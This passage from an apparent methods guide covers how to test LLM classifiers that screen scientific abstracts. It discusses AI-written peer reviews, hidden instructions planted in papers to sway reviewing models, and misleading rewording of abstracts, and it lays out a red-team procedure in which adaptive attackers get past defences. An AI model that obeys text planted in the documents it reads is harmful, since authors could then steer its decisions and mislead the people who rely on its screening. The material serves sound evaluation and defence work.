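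Reviewers also use models on their own initiative. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram did the analysis after a researcher who was suspicious of the reviews of his own papers offered a reward for one, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025).

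Pangram benefits commercially from a striking result, but it sensibly tested its software on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It says the software never confused fully human with fully AI-generated text. This is reassuring about false alarms on older reviews, but it doesn't show how the software handles a review that a person drafted and a model then rewrote. The software also can't show who chose the rating, since a reviewer may read a paper, decide on a score and leave only the writing to a model.

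The 21% at ICLR and the 1% at ICML measure different things. ICML counted only reviewers who had promised not to use a model and whose reviews contained both planted phrases. ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it, and Pangram looked for any text that resembled a model's.

If Pangram's figure is right, an instruction hidden in a typical ICLR paper would have had a good chance of reaching a model. The conference had about four reviews per paper. If the fully AI-generated reviews were spread at random, 61% of papers received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴), and about 20% received two or more.

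A hidden instruction affects a paper's acceptance only if the model reads and follows it, the reviewer keeps the inflated rating, and that rating changes a decision based on several reviews. The reviewer's own request can block the attack. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review or critical comments, hidden instructions didn't change its answer. Some accepted ICML papers contained such instructions, and comparing their reviews with reviews of the same papers without the hidden text would show whether the instructions mattered. ICML published no such comparison, so those papers may have been accepted on merit.

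## What has been tested in classifiers that read abstracts, and what has not

Researchers usually test a classifier that reads abstracts by giving it the search results from a finished review and counting how many of the reviewers' decisions it reproduces. This measures accuracy on ordinary abstracts. It can also measure robustness to the choice of model if they test several models, and repeatability if they repeat the runs. It doesn't test robustness to misleading texts unless researchers write such texts and include them.

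### Four recent validation studies

Screening studies mostly report sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of irrelevant papers that the classifier excludes.

*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested eight models on two mental-health reviews. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open models on a review of software that automates reviews. In *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a cheap model screened abstracts from ten medical reviews and a stronger one rechecked the doubtful cases. Yamoah and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 1.2 billion parameters and used it to screen papers on generative AI in computing education.

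| Study | Abstracts (relevant ones) | Models | Sensitivity | Specificity | Repeat runs | Texts written to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godhwani and Benrimoh, smaller review | 821 (63) | 8 | 52–100% | 65–94% | None | None |
| Godhwani and Benrimoh, larger review | 7,741 (71) | 7 | 21–80% | 82–99% | None | None |
| Zabaleta and Lin | 1,800 (at most 52) | 22 | 100% for the chosen panel | At least 92% | None described | None described |
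| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 9,515 (1,052) | 2, plus 5 for comparison | Main text gives only F1, 0.56 | Main text gives only F1 | None described | None described |
| Yamoah and colleagues | 8,277 (34) | 1 | 91% | 86% | Three, all identical | None described |

The ranges for the larger mental-health review come from the original prompt and exclude GPT-5-nano, whose published counts are inconsistent with each other. Zabaleta and Lin report precision (27.5%) instead of specificity, but with at most 52 relevant papers, that precision implies a specificity of at least 92%.

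Most of the sensitivity figures are based on only a few relevant papers. Yamoah and colleagues' fine-tuned model found 31 of 34 relevant papers, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. It also marked about 1,120 irrelevant papers as relevant.

The perfect score in *SciLitBench* has a further weakness, which is that Zabaleta and Lin tried many combinations of models and voting rules and chose the most precise one that found every relevant paper in the test set. They then ran it on another 40,981 records. It selected 4,165, of which people confirmed 1,767 as relevant. A check of 500 rejected records found two relevant ones, which Zabaleta and Lin describe as a low rate of missed papers. But the combination had rejected 36,816 records, so that rate implies about 147 missed papers and a sensitivity of about 92%. Because the sample contained only two misses,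 the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

A good result on one review may not hold for the next. Gemini Flash found 62 of the 63 relevant papers in the smaller mental-health review but only 15 of the 71 in the larger one. Reorganising the criteria and pushing the model towards inclusion raised the number found in the larger review to 39, but also raised the number of papers to read from 64 to 568. The best model can also differ between reviews. In one of the ten medical reviews, GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 0.30 and the small open model Gemma 3 4B had 0.63, while in another GPT-4.1-mini had 0.49 and Gemma 0.35. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports that how well prompts perform also varies between reviews.

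The human decisions used as the reference are also imperfect. When people repeated the screening for the medical reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used, they scored within the models' range of accuracy. Results also depend on which human decisions are used as the reference. GPT-5-mini found all 63 papers that the smaller mental-health review finally included, but only 140 of the 191 that its reviewers had chosen to read in full.

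### Why the missing repeat runs matter

Godhwani and Benrimoh built a tool that can screen each abstract several times, but they didn't use that feature in their study, and their results suggest that they should have. GPT-5-mini alone found 57 of the 71 relevant papers in the larger review. When they paired it with Grok-4-fast and kept a paper if either model accepted it, the pair found only 39. Under this rule, a pair should find at least as many papers as either model alone, so unless the figures are wrong, GPT-5-mini rejected at least 18 papers that it had accepted before. Random variation or an undocumented difference in set-up could explain this. Repeated runs with a fixed set-up would have shown how much random variation to expect.

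Yamoah and colleagues report perfect agreement between three runs, but the decoding method may have guaranteed it. They say that the runs used different temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. They also say that the model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. If all three runs used greedy decoding, the temperature had no effect and the answers had to match.

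*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025) describes a more thorough design. The researchers developed prompts on one part of a review of treatments for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, tested them on another part, and used papers from two later updates for a final validation. They also asked whether the model answers consistently when it reads the same record several times.

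A misleading abstract could also get past a system that rechecks only low-confidence answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for its confidence in each answer and sent the abstract to GPT-4.1 if the confidence was below 0.9. They sent 13% of abstracts, which raised F1 from 0.552 to 0.563. An abstract that led GPT-4.1-mini to give a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.9 would not be rechecked. Godhwani and Benrimoh found that, even without such abstracts, the confidence single models reported was a poor guide to whether they were right.

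### The nearest tests on abstracts

Some experiments change abstracts, or the details supplied with them, to see whether a model's answer changes. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested a classifier that labels the type of study, much like the one in the sleep-drug example. It reads the title and abstract together with details such as the journal and keywords. They had noticed that it gave one randomised trial of eye anaesthesia only a 45% probability of being one. The abstract stated the design, but much of the classifier's attention was on the medical vocabulary.

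To test for this weakness, Ming and colleagues replaced diseases, drugs and other topical terms while keeping the study design the same. For example, a sentence about case-control studies of colorectal cancer became one about bladder cancer. The hardest version of the test replaced every such term and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. They then trained new versions of the classifier, partly by hiding the topical terms in half of the training texts. They report that this can improve robustness without the usual loss of accuracy on ordinary texts, because the classifier relies more on explicit statements of method and less on the topic.

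That is an improvement when the topic changes by accident, but it may not help against an author who wants the wrong label. The misleading sleep-drug abstract keeps its topic and uses words common in trial reports, such as "randomly selected" and "control values". These words might more easily fool a classifier trained to look for words about method. Testing this would require the reverse experiment, which keeps the topic the same and makes the description of the method misleading.

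*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) comes closer to a test of misleading abstracts. It tested language models on partly artificial trial abstracts with and without spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. The models overestimated the treatment's benefit when spin was present, and all but one were more susceptible to it than the study's reference level. When models rewrote the abstracts in simpler language, the new versions tended to keep the spin, so simplifying abstracts before scoring may not remove it. But the models were estimating how well a treatment works, while a screening classifier may only need to determine whether the study tested the treatment.

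*ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) is the oldest of these experiments and has one of the clearest designs. It used ten pairs of abstracts in which one was better by construction, for example because it was identical to the other except for an additional result. It therefore didn't have to show that merit stayed the same, which is a difficulty in the rewording experiments. GPT-4 chose the worse abstract in six pairs. In one it followed an embedded instruction, and in others bombastic language, a preference for positive results or the name of an algorithm seems to have swayed it. Buzzwords and the authors' identities didn't mislead it. The experiment tested each weakness with only about one pair, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

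Authors may also gain an advantage by letting a model write the abstract, even if they aren't trying to mislead anyone. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, had GPT-4 write new abstracts for 100 papers from their full texts, at about the original length. They showed eight models the old and new abstracts as if they belonged to different papers, and asked which paper to include in a literature review. The models chose the one with the GPT-4 abstract 52% to 82% of the time, and 73% on average.

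Human assistants chose the GPT-4 abstracts 60% of the time, or 65% excluding cases where they had no preference, which the models' figures also exclude. The machine-written abstracts may simply have been better, and Laurito and colleagues call this result inconclusive. The selecting models date from 2024 or earlier. If newer models share the preference, a classifier that must choose a fixed number of papers could disadvantage authors who write without a model.

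### Adding an author's name or CV

A test for authorship bias can keep an abstract's wording the same and change the information about its author. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3 score abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and biology. The models scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including grammar, results and originality.

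The researchers added invented CVs to 500 abstracts, testing separately a version that made the first author look distinguished and one that made them look undistinguished. They added the name of a famous researcher in the field to another 1,000 abstracts. Undistinguished CVs had the most consistent effect, and lowered scores most with Claude and Mixtral. Distinguished CVs had the weakest effect. The smaller Llama model was affected least overall. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models know more about authors and institutions.

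The effects are probably overstated because of how the researchers chose the abstracts to analyse. Many abstracts already had the top score, so a distinguished CV couldn't raise it. The researchers therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Regression to the mean could produce both the increases and the decreases even if the addition only changed scores at random. Running every prompt twice gave identical scores, but this doesn't rule out random changes from the addition, because even harmless added text could change a score.

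A neutral CV would have shown how much scores change when the added text contains no information about status. The test of famous names has the same weakness, because the original prompt contained no name and an unknown researcher's name might also have changed the scores. Each experiment also involved up to 200 combinations of model, field and criterion, of which about ten would appear significant by chance.

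A fairer comparison would subtract each abstract's score with the undistinguished CV from its score with the distinguished one, as in the comparison of assertive and cautious rewrites. Sajeva and Merialdo have published all their scores, so other researchers could do this for the 500 abstracts. Meanwhile, an operator can avoid the problem by sending the model only the title and abstract, as many screening tools already do.

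### The direct test that searches did not find

Four literature searches in 2026 found no test of a screening or topic classifier with abstracts written to mislead it. Three were arXiv searches for attacks on abstract screening, prompt injection in abstracts, and the robustness of topic classifiers for abstracts. The fourth was a search of PubMed, a database of medical research, for manipulated abstracts in screening. The 24 results were judged by their titles and excerpts. The searches didn't cover risk classifiers, the wider web or the news, so such tests may exist there or under other names.

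Classifiers of other short texts have had much more testing of this kind. In *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024) attacked classifiers for propaganda, rumours, false claims and heavily partisan news, using about 400 texts for each task. They measured how much each edit changed the text and how many attempts it took. In one example, the attack program tried 26 versions of a sentence before it found a one-word replacement that made the classifier stop labelling it as propaganda. Newer and larger models were often easier to fool than older ones. Attacks were up to 27% more successful on Google's Gemma than on BERT, a much smaller model from 2018.

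More recent models are vulnerable too. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) changed GPT-4o's answer for 47% to 97% of the spam, hateful, toxic and false texts it had first classified correctly, depending on the dataset.

These rates can't be applied directly to abstracts, because small changes matter more in scientific text. In *Analyzing Robustness of Automatic Scientific Claim Verification Tools against Adversarial Rephrasing Attacks*, Layne, Ratul and colleagues (2024) tested programs that check scientific claims, such as claims about vaccines. Standard attack tools often changed a claim's meaning entirely. When they kept the meaning, they usually changed only one word, so they missed many of the checkers' weaknesses. An edit could also change the meaning of an abstract. If it turns "patients chose their treatment" into "patients received their treatment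 at random", a classifier that changes its answer has responded correctly to the new text.

### Why results from whole papers carry over only in part

Researchers have tested the scoring of whole papers more carefully. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (2026) tested the effect of hidden instructions on three models, using four versions of a urology paper, one sound and three with a planted flaw, and 30 repeats per condition. A tester can use this design to measure noise and the effect of attacks in the same experiment, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for an abstract classifier.

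An abstract classifier is in some ways easier to mislead than a model that reviews whole papers. The classifier sees only what the author chose to put in the abstract, whereas the reviewing model also sees methods and tables that may contradict a misleading abstract.

In other ways, a screening classifier is harder to mislead, because it often has to answer a factual question instead of judging novelty or importance. Calling a study of mice "the first of its kind" might raise its score for originality, but it shouldn't cause the study to be classified as human research. To change the answer to a factual question, an author usually has to leave something out, word it ambiguously or lie. The results on assertive wording are therefore more relevant to scoring research quality from abstracts than to deciding whether an abstract reports a randomised trial.

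Rewording an abstract can also raise a classifier's score without changing its yes-or-no label. Suppose rewording raises the probability by 0.1 for every irrelevant abstract, and the threshold is 0.5. If 20 of 1,000 such abstracts start between 0.4 and 0.5 and the rest start below 0.4, the rewording changes at most 20 labels, or 2%, although the average score rises as much as in a successful attack on a reviewing model. But an author whose abstract is among those 20 needs only a small edit, and might find it by trying a few versions on a public model.

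The effect of a misleading abstract also depends on whether anyone later reads the full text. In a systematic review, people normally read the full text of papers that pass the first screen, so they can catch a before-and-after study that passed as a trial. They don't normally read the rejected papers. When a researcher uses a classifier to count trials in a database of 50,000 abstracts, nobody reads the full texts, so a study wrongly counted as a trial stays in the count.

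### Who has a reason to mislead a classifier

The gap in testing probably arose because authors seemed to have no motive to mislead a classifier that reads abstracts. Most authors write an abstract before anyone has planned the review that will screen it, so they don't know its criteria, and they gain little from being included by mistake. The researchers who build these tools worry about missing relevant papers and about the hours that reviewers spend reading, so they measure those. By contrast, people who spread false news on social media lose their audience when a credibility classifier blocks them. Przybyła and colleagues assume that these people have both the motive and the opportunity to experiment with the classifier.

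The assumption about scientific authors was never entirely safe. *Caught in the Web of Words* cites a systematic review that found spin more common in trials whose main result wasn't statistically significant. The trials' authors presumably wanted to impress editors and readers, but a language model is given the same wording.

The motive is stronger when a classifier's answer affects the author. A university benefits if a model gives its articles four stars, and a researcher benefits if an editor's screening tool sends a manuscript on to reviewers. A drug company may want its study to count as a randomised trial in a review that influences which treatments doctors use. In each case, the author could use published criteria or earlier decisions to learn roughly what the classifier looks for.

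If a risk flag leads to a security review, a delay or a refusal to publish, an author may omit details from the abstract to avoid being flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging helps only if the abstract still contains some sign of the risk.

Ordinary validation wouldn't reveal this, because it uses abstracts whose authors had no flag to avoid. Suppose a risk classifier catches 95% of risky abstracts in validation. Once it is in use, half of the authors with risky papers reword their abstracts, and the classifier misses 60% of the reworded abstracts it would otherwise have caught. It then catches 38% of the reworded abstracts and 95% of the others, or about 67% overall. The operator would see fewer flags and might conclude that authors were submitting fewer risky papers.

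## How to test a scoring system, step by step

Ordinary validation doesn't test a classifier on texts written to mislead it. The procedure below does, using the sleep-drug classifier as an example. All the figures for this classifier are invented, but those credited to named works are real.

### Step 1: write the threat model

Before scoring anything, the tester writes down the threat model. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) gives an unusually exact example. The attacker tries to turn a correct answer from Jev, the commercial judge that returns only fixed-form answers, into a wrong one. The attacker may add up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each, query Jev up to 100 times per case and see its probabilities. The comments may not state new facts, claim authority or tell Jev what to answer, and the attacker may not change the case record.

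In the threat model given earlier for the sleep-drug classifier, the author could try 20 drafts on a public chatbot. For the test, the attacker also has the classifier's prompt and can try the 20 drafts on the classifier itself, but every statement in a draft must be true of the study. If few of these drafts succeed, a weaker attacker is unlikely to do better.

Before running the test, the tester also sets the highest success rate the operator can accept, here 5%. A tester who has seen the results may be tempted to choose a limit that the classifier meets.

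### Step 2: measure the noise floor

The tester runs the classifier several times on every unedited abstract, with the same settings that will be used in practice. Turning off randomness only for the test would make the classifier's scores look more consistent than they will be.

Rerunning a model can change many of its answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, and changed their verdicts about 13% and 14% of the time. One of the models changed its verdict on a single reasoning question 56% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases in one benchmark.

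An average doesn't show which abstracts change. Suppose the classifier rejects 300 abstracts, then accepts 12 of them (4%) on a rerun. All 300 might have a 4% chance of acceptance, or 24 might have a 50% chance and the rest none. After five runs the tester can usually tell which is true, because in the second case all the changes occur among the same 24 abstracts.

A low noise floor is not evidence that a scoring system is robust. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable models on two benchmarks, but reversing the order of the two answers it was comparing changed 18.9% of its verdicts on one benchmark and 36.7% on the other.

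### Step 3: swap models and prompts

Next, the tester runs the same abstracts through other models and starts by measuring how much of the difference in scores comes from severity, meaning how harshly each model grades overall. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The models differed in severity by up to 219 points, although their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Recalibrating with human scores for 30 to 100 essays corrected most of the error that recalibration can remove. In the worst case, it cut the share of essays that a model wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. The models still disagreed about particular essays after the correction.

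For the sleep-drug classifier, the tester can adjust one model's threshold until both models find the same number of trials, and then compare the abstracts each model wrongly accepts. If these are mostly different, the models differ in more than strictness.

A test of prompt wording needs a control for noise, because a model can give different labels even when the prompt is repeated exactly. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had each model judge every item four times, twice with one prompt and twice with a reworded one. If the sleep-drug classifier gives the same label to 97% of abstracts when the prompt is repeated and 92% when it is reworded, rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points. This difference can make a noisy model look robust, because its agreement is already low when the prompt is repeated and has less room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore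 don't interpret the difference when agreement with a repeated prompt is below 90%.

Across their 25 models, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most when models rated summaries from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next most affected task. This is a reason to ask for simple decisions where possible. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend evaluating each screening criterion separately, so in the sleep-drug prompt you could first ask whether patients were randomly assigned to groups, and then whether one group took a sleep drug.

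Larger changes to a prompt need a new test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a prompt with reordered criteria as a new measuring instrument.

### Step 4: build paired texts

The tester then edits abstracts in two ways. An invariance test uses edits that don't change the correct label. A contrast set, a term from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), uses small edits that change the correct label.

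| Before the edit | After the edit | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "All 40 patients, drawn at random from our clinic, took the drug." | "All 40 randomly selected patients received active treatment." | Stays "not a trial" |
| "We randomised patients to the drug or a placebo." | "A coin toss decided who took the drug and who took a placebo." | Stays "trial" |
| "Patients chose the drug or sleep training." | "A coin toss assigned patients to the drug or sleep training." | Changes to "trial" |
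| "We randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo." | "We gave the drug to randomly selected patients." | Changes to "not a trial" |

The results of invariance tests and contrast tests mean little without each other. A classifier that always answers "not a trial" passes every invariance test but fails every contrast test, and one that changes its answer after any edit passes every contrast test but fails every invariance test.

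A model can correctly ignore harmless edits and still miss edits that should change its verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as changes of layout or word order, but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim overreach. Extending a claim to a new domain changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, and removing a hedge such as "may" only 21.0%. A test with only harmless edits would have missed this weakness. Both rates depend on the threshold, so the researchers compare models that keep their verdicts after harmless edits at similar rates.

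Simple shortcuts shouldn't be able to pass the test. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that rules based only on surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. For the sleep-drug classifier, the tester can try the rule "answer 'trial' if the abstract contains 'random'". This rule gets at least one version wrong in every row of the table above.

The first row of the table is a fact-preserving manipulation, which rewords a text misleadingly but adds no facts. Wang and colleagues point out that if the classifier was right before such an edit, any change in its answer must be wrong. This doesn't hold if the edit adds facts, because the correct answer may then change too. An earlier attack on Jev changed 125 of 221 correct decisions (57%), but an independent check found new facts in 99 of the 125. Only 24 passed the whole check, which lowers the success rate to 11%.

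Authors can also leave facts out of an abstract. A better prompt or model may help with misleading wording, but not with an abstract that lacks the facts needed for a correct answer. The tester should therefore build separate test sets for misleading wording and omission, and report a success rate for each.

### Step 5: have experts confirm the labels

An edit can accidentally change a text's meaning, as the tests on scientific claims showed. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* when they replaced words in students' answers with synonyms. Some of the resulting loss of accuracy may therefore have come from changes in meaning rather than errors by the model.

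For the sleep-drug classifier, experts decide from the full paper or a trial register whether the study was a randomised trial. Separately, they read the two abstracts in random order, without knowing which one was edited or what the classifier answered, and mark any fact that differs or any statement that is untrue.

Chen, Chen and colleagues used a similar blind check on 478 edits. Three people judged whether the second sentence of each pair claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement was below 0.75, and this removed two types that were supposed to be harmless. One of them inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. Most annotators saw a change of meaning in 67.4% of the first batch of 46 pairs. After the researchers added an automatic filter for such phrases, this fell to 10.9%.

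Control pairs show whether the experts are paying attention. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, included one pair of identical abstracts and one in which they had reversed a result. They kept the answers of 21 of 22 participants, who found the same core content in 88.9% of the other comparisons. Those comparisons used only six pairs, one for each type of edit, so they give little assurance about the edits participants didn't see. Experts should check every pair in the final test if possible. If they reject a fifth of the pairs, the tester needs 375 to end up with 300.

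A language model is a poor substitute for these experts, because an attack may exploit its errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared attacks that try to get harmful answers out of chatbots. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variants had the highest success rate when a model judged the answers, but the lowest after correction with human labels. Much of its apparent success came from giving the judge many chances to make a mistake.

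### Step 6: let the attacker adapt

A defence that works against recorded attacks can still fail against new ones. Wang and colleagues told Jev to disregard the outside comments, which blocked 55% of the attacks that had worked before. When the attacker searched again with the defence in place, the instruction reduced successes by only 30%. Sending low-confidence answers to a person blocked 64% of recorded attacks, but reduced successes by only 38% after a new search. The attacker of the sleep-drug classifier should therefore write new drafts after every change to the prompt, model or threshold.

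Giving the writing model specific tactics helped the attack more than searching for the best tactic in each case. Wang and colleagues gave the model four tactics, such as reinterpreting a fact or arguing for another reading of the criterion. The attack succeeded in 21 of 59 cases with these tactics and in five with one general instruction. Choosing among the four tactics at random also gave 21 successes. A stronger writing model raised the success rate from 34% to 58%, counting only attacks that added no facts.

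The highest score found in the search tends to overstate how good that rewording is, because random noise helps determine which score is highest. If 20 rewordings are equally good and their scoring noise is normally distributed, the highest score will average about 1.9 standard deviations above their true average. For example, if each rewording has a true average probability of 0.42 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will average about 0.51, which is above the threshold of 0.5.

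The same happens with labels. If each reading has a 4% chance of accepting any abstract by luck, 20 useless rewordings produce at least one acceptance for 56% of abstracts (1 − 0.96²⁰). If instead 24 of the 300 abstracts have a 50% chance and the rest have none, the figure is about 8%. In both cases, the tester has to choose the winning rewording first, then score it again and count only the new score, unless the system lets authors resubmit until they pass. In that case, lucky acceptances count toward the success rate because authors can benefit from them.

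To guard against attacks that succeeded by chance, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the answer past the boundary by a set margin. They then queried each successful text five more times. Jev gave the wrong answer every time for 72 of the 75 texts that had succeeded against it.

Scoring a text again doesn't help when a classifier always gives the same text the same score. Different wordings can still raise or lower the score haphazardly, and the best of several will usually score higher than the original. This makes the results of Chen, Zeng and colleagues harder to interpret, because they turned off random sampling and tried up to ten rewordings of each abstract. They report that a single fixed template failed to raise the score for 53% to 76% of the papers whose score rose with at least one version. A lucky wording does work against that particular model,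 but it doesn't show that the intended tactic caused the rise. To find out, the tester can try the same number of neutral paraphrases.

They also found that edits raised the scores of low-scoring papers and lowered those of high-scoring ones. As in the experiment with authors' CVs, the added or changed words could produce this pattern by shifting scores haphazardly, even if repeated runs on the same text gave identical scores.

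### Step 7: hold back texts and models

The tester uses one set of abstracts to write the prompt, set the threshold and develop tactics, and keeps another for the final test. Abstracts from the same research group or review should stay in the same set, because they may share wording. If the tester adjusts the classifier after seeing the final results, those abstracts become part of the development set and the next test needs new ones.

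Holding back some models during development makes it possible to test whether a finding applies beyond the model used. Wang and colleagues' attack produced wrong answers in 47% to 67% of the cases that five other models had answered correctly, 1.7 to 3.6 times Jev's rate on the same cases, so tests on Jev alone would have understated the problem. The held-back models should come from several companies. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that models from one company share training data and methods, and two of their four main claims failed when they grouped the models by company.

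### Step 8: repeat the test after an update

A new version of a model may score differently under the same prompt. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Agreement with human scores also changed in four pairs, so resetting the threshold may not be enough. One model became unavailable during the study.

A small set of texts with recorded scores can detect such shifts. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, but the smallest would have required about 100. The operator of the sleep-drug classifier could rescore the same 100 abstracts every month and compare the probabilities, which reveal small shifts better than yes-or-no labels do. A new version could still be vulnerable to the old attacks even if its probabilities on honest abstracts are unchanged, so the operator would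 need to search for attacks again after every known update.

### A worked example

Suppose the final test has 300 abstracts of studies that aren't randomised trials, all of which the classifier rejected on a first reading. The attacker writes 20 drafts of each and chooses the one with the highest score. The classifier then reads each original and each winning draft once more:

| | Rewording accepted | Rewording rejected | Total |
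|---|---|---|---|
| Original accepted on rerun | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Original rejected on rerun | 37 | 251 | 288 |
| Total | 45 | 255 | 300 |

The classifier accepts 45 of the rewordings (15%) and 12 of the originals (4%). A 95% Wilson interval, the kind that Wang and colleagues report, gives the range of true rates that fit a result. For a proportion p from n texts, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

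This gives 11.4% to 19.5% for the rewordings and 2.3% to 6.9% for the reruns.

Both readings concern the same study, so the comparison is paired, and only the 41 abstracts with different answers provide evidence of an effect. Only the reworded version passed in 37 of these, and only the original passed in the other four. If rewording had no effect, either outcome would be equally likely for each abstract, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in ten million tests. The estimated effect is (37 − 4) / 300, or 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 15.

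Rerunning the originals controls for noise between runs, but not for the effect of rewording itself. Suppose the attacker also picks the highest-scoring of 20 neutral paraphrases of each abstract, and the classifier accepts 21 of these picks (7%) when it reads them again. Then only 8 of the 11 points can be attributed to misleading wording.

The interval is also valid only if the 300 texts are independent. If they were five rewordings each of 60 abstracts, and the results for rewordings of the same abstract correlated at 0.4, they would count as about 115 independent texts under the effective-votes formula (300 / (1 + 4 × 0.4)). The interval for the 15% would then widen to about 10% to 23%.

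The 15% also doesn't predict how many misleading abstracts will pass in use, because that depends on how many authors try. If authors reworded 2% of the abstracts from 10,000 such studies this well, about 30 of those 200 would pass.

Even a test with no failures would leave some doubt. If the scoring system failed on 1% of misleading texts, a test of 300 would still show no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in n texts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 texts without a failure.

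### Testing a panel as a whole

If several models vote, the tester tests the panel as a single scorer. The noise floor is how often the panel's final answer changes on a rerun, and the attacker chooses drafts based on the panel's combined result. Testing each member separately can't show how often the same text fools several of them.

Suppose three models each accept 45 of the 300 reworded abstracts, and a majority vote of the three accepts 36. If their errors were independent, the vote would accept about 18, so shared errors have removed most of the protection expected from the panel. The tester should also compare the panel with its best member at an equal reading workload.

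Recording each vote shows how well disagreement would identify the successes. If 24 of the 36 successes come from two-to-one votes, sending split votes to a person would catch most of them.

### What to do with the results

The operator had set a limit of 5%, and the whole interval around the 15% result is above it. Nine acceptances in 300 would be inconclusive, because 3% is below the limit but its interval runs from 1.6% to 5.6%. The tester would then need more texts.

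Changing the threshold is the easiest fix if it separates misleading abstracts from real trials. Suppose that raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the accepted rewordings from 45 to six, and the trials found from 95 to 93 out of 100. The change is worthwhile if the result holds when the attacker searches for rewordings that pass the new threshold. If misleading and honest abstracts get similar scores, no threshold will work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in models used to judge whether answers are harmful. Their scores often separated harmful from harmless answers little better than chance.

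Human review is the next option, but checking only uncertain answers isn't enough. Deng and colleagues ran a model ten times on each student answer and left the grading to a person when too few runs agreed. On a two-label task, this raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share of answers the model graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. Like the confidence check described earlier, this rule can miss a misleading text, because the model may give it the same wrong answer every time. For the sleep-drug classifier, it is safer to have someone read the full paper for every abstract the classifier accepts. If that is too much work, reading a random sample of those papers will at least give an estimate of how many were wrongly accepted.

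The operator shouldn't deploy the classifier if the success rate stays above the limit and nobody will check the papers it accepts, as when a researcher uses it to count trials in a database. Nor should the operator deploy a classifier that misses many of the factual edits in the contrast set, however well it resists misleading wording. If experts can't agree on the correct labels, the operator has to rewrite the criteria before any test can show whether the classifier is fit to deploy.

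### What to report

Test results are of little use to others without the conditions that produced them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a "Judge Card" for publishing a judge's reliability alongside its accuracy. For a classifier of abstracts, a report should include:

- the model version, full prompt, settings, threshold and voting rule, with the test date;
- the threat model, the criterion for success and the limit set in advance;
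- the number of texts, where they came from, and which ones the tester held back;
- the noise floor, and the results for other models and prompts;
- success rates on both kinds of paired text, with intervals and counts, and with omissions separate from misleading wording;
- how experts checked the labels, how often they agreed and how many pairs they rejected;
- the number of drafts per text, how the attacker chose the winner, and the results of fresh scoring and of neutral paraphrases;
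- the decision that followed, and what will trigger the next test.
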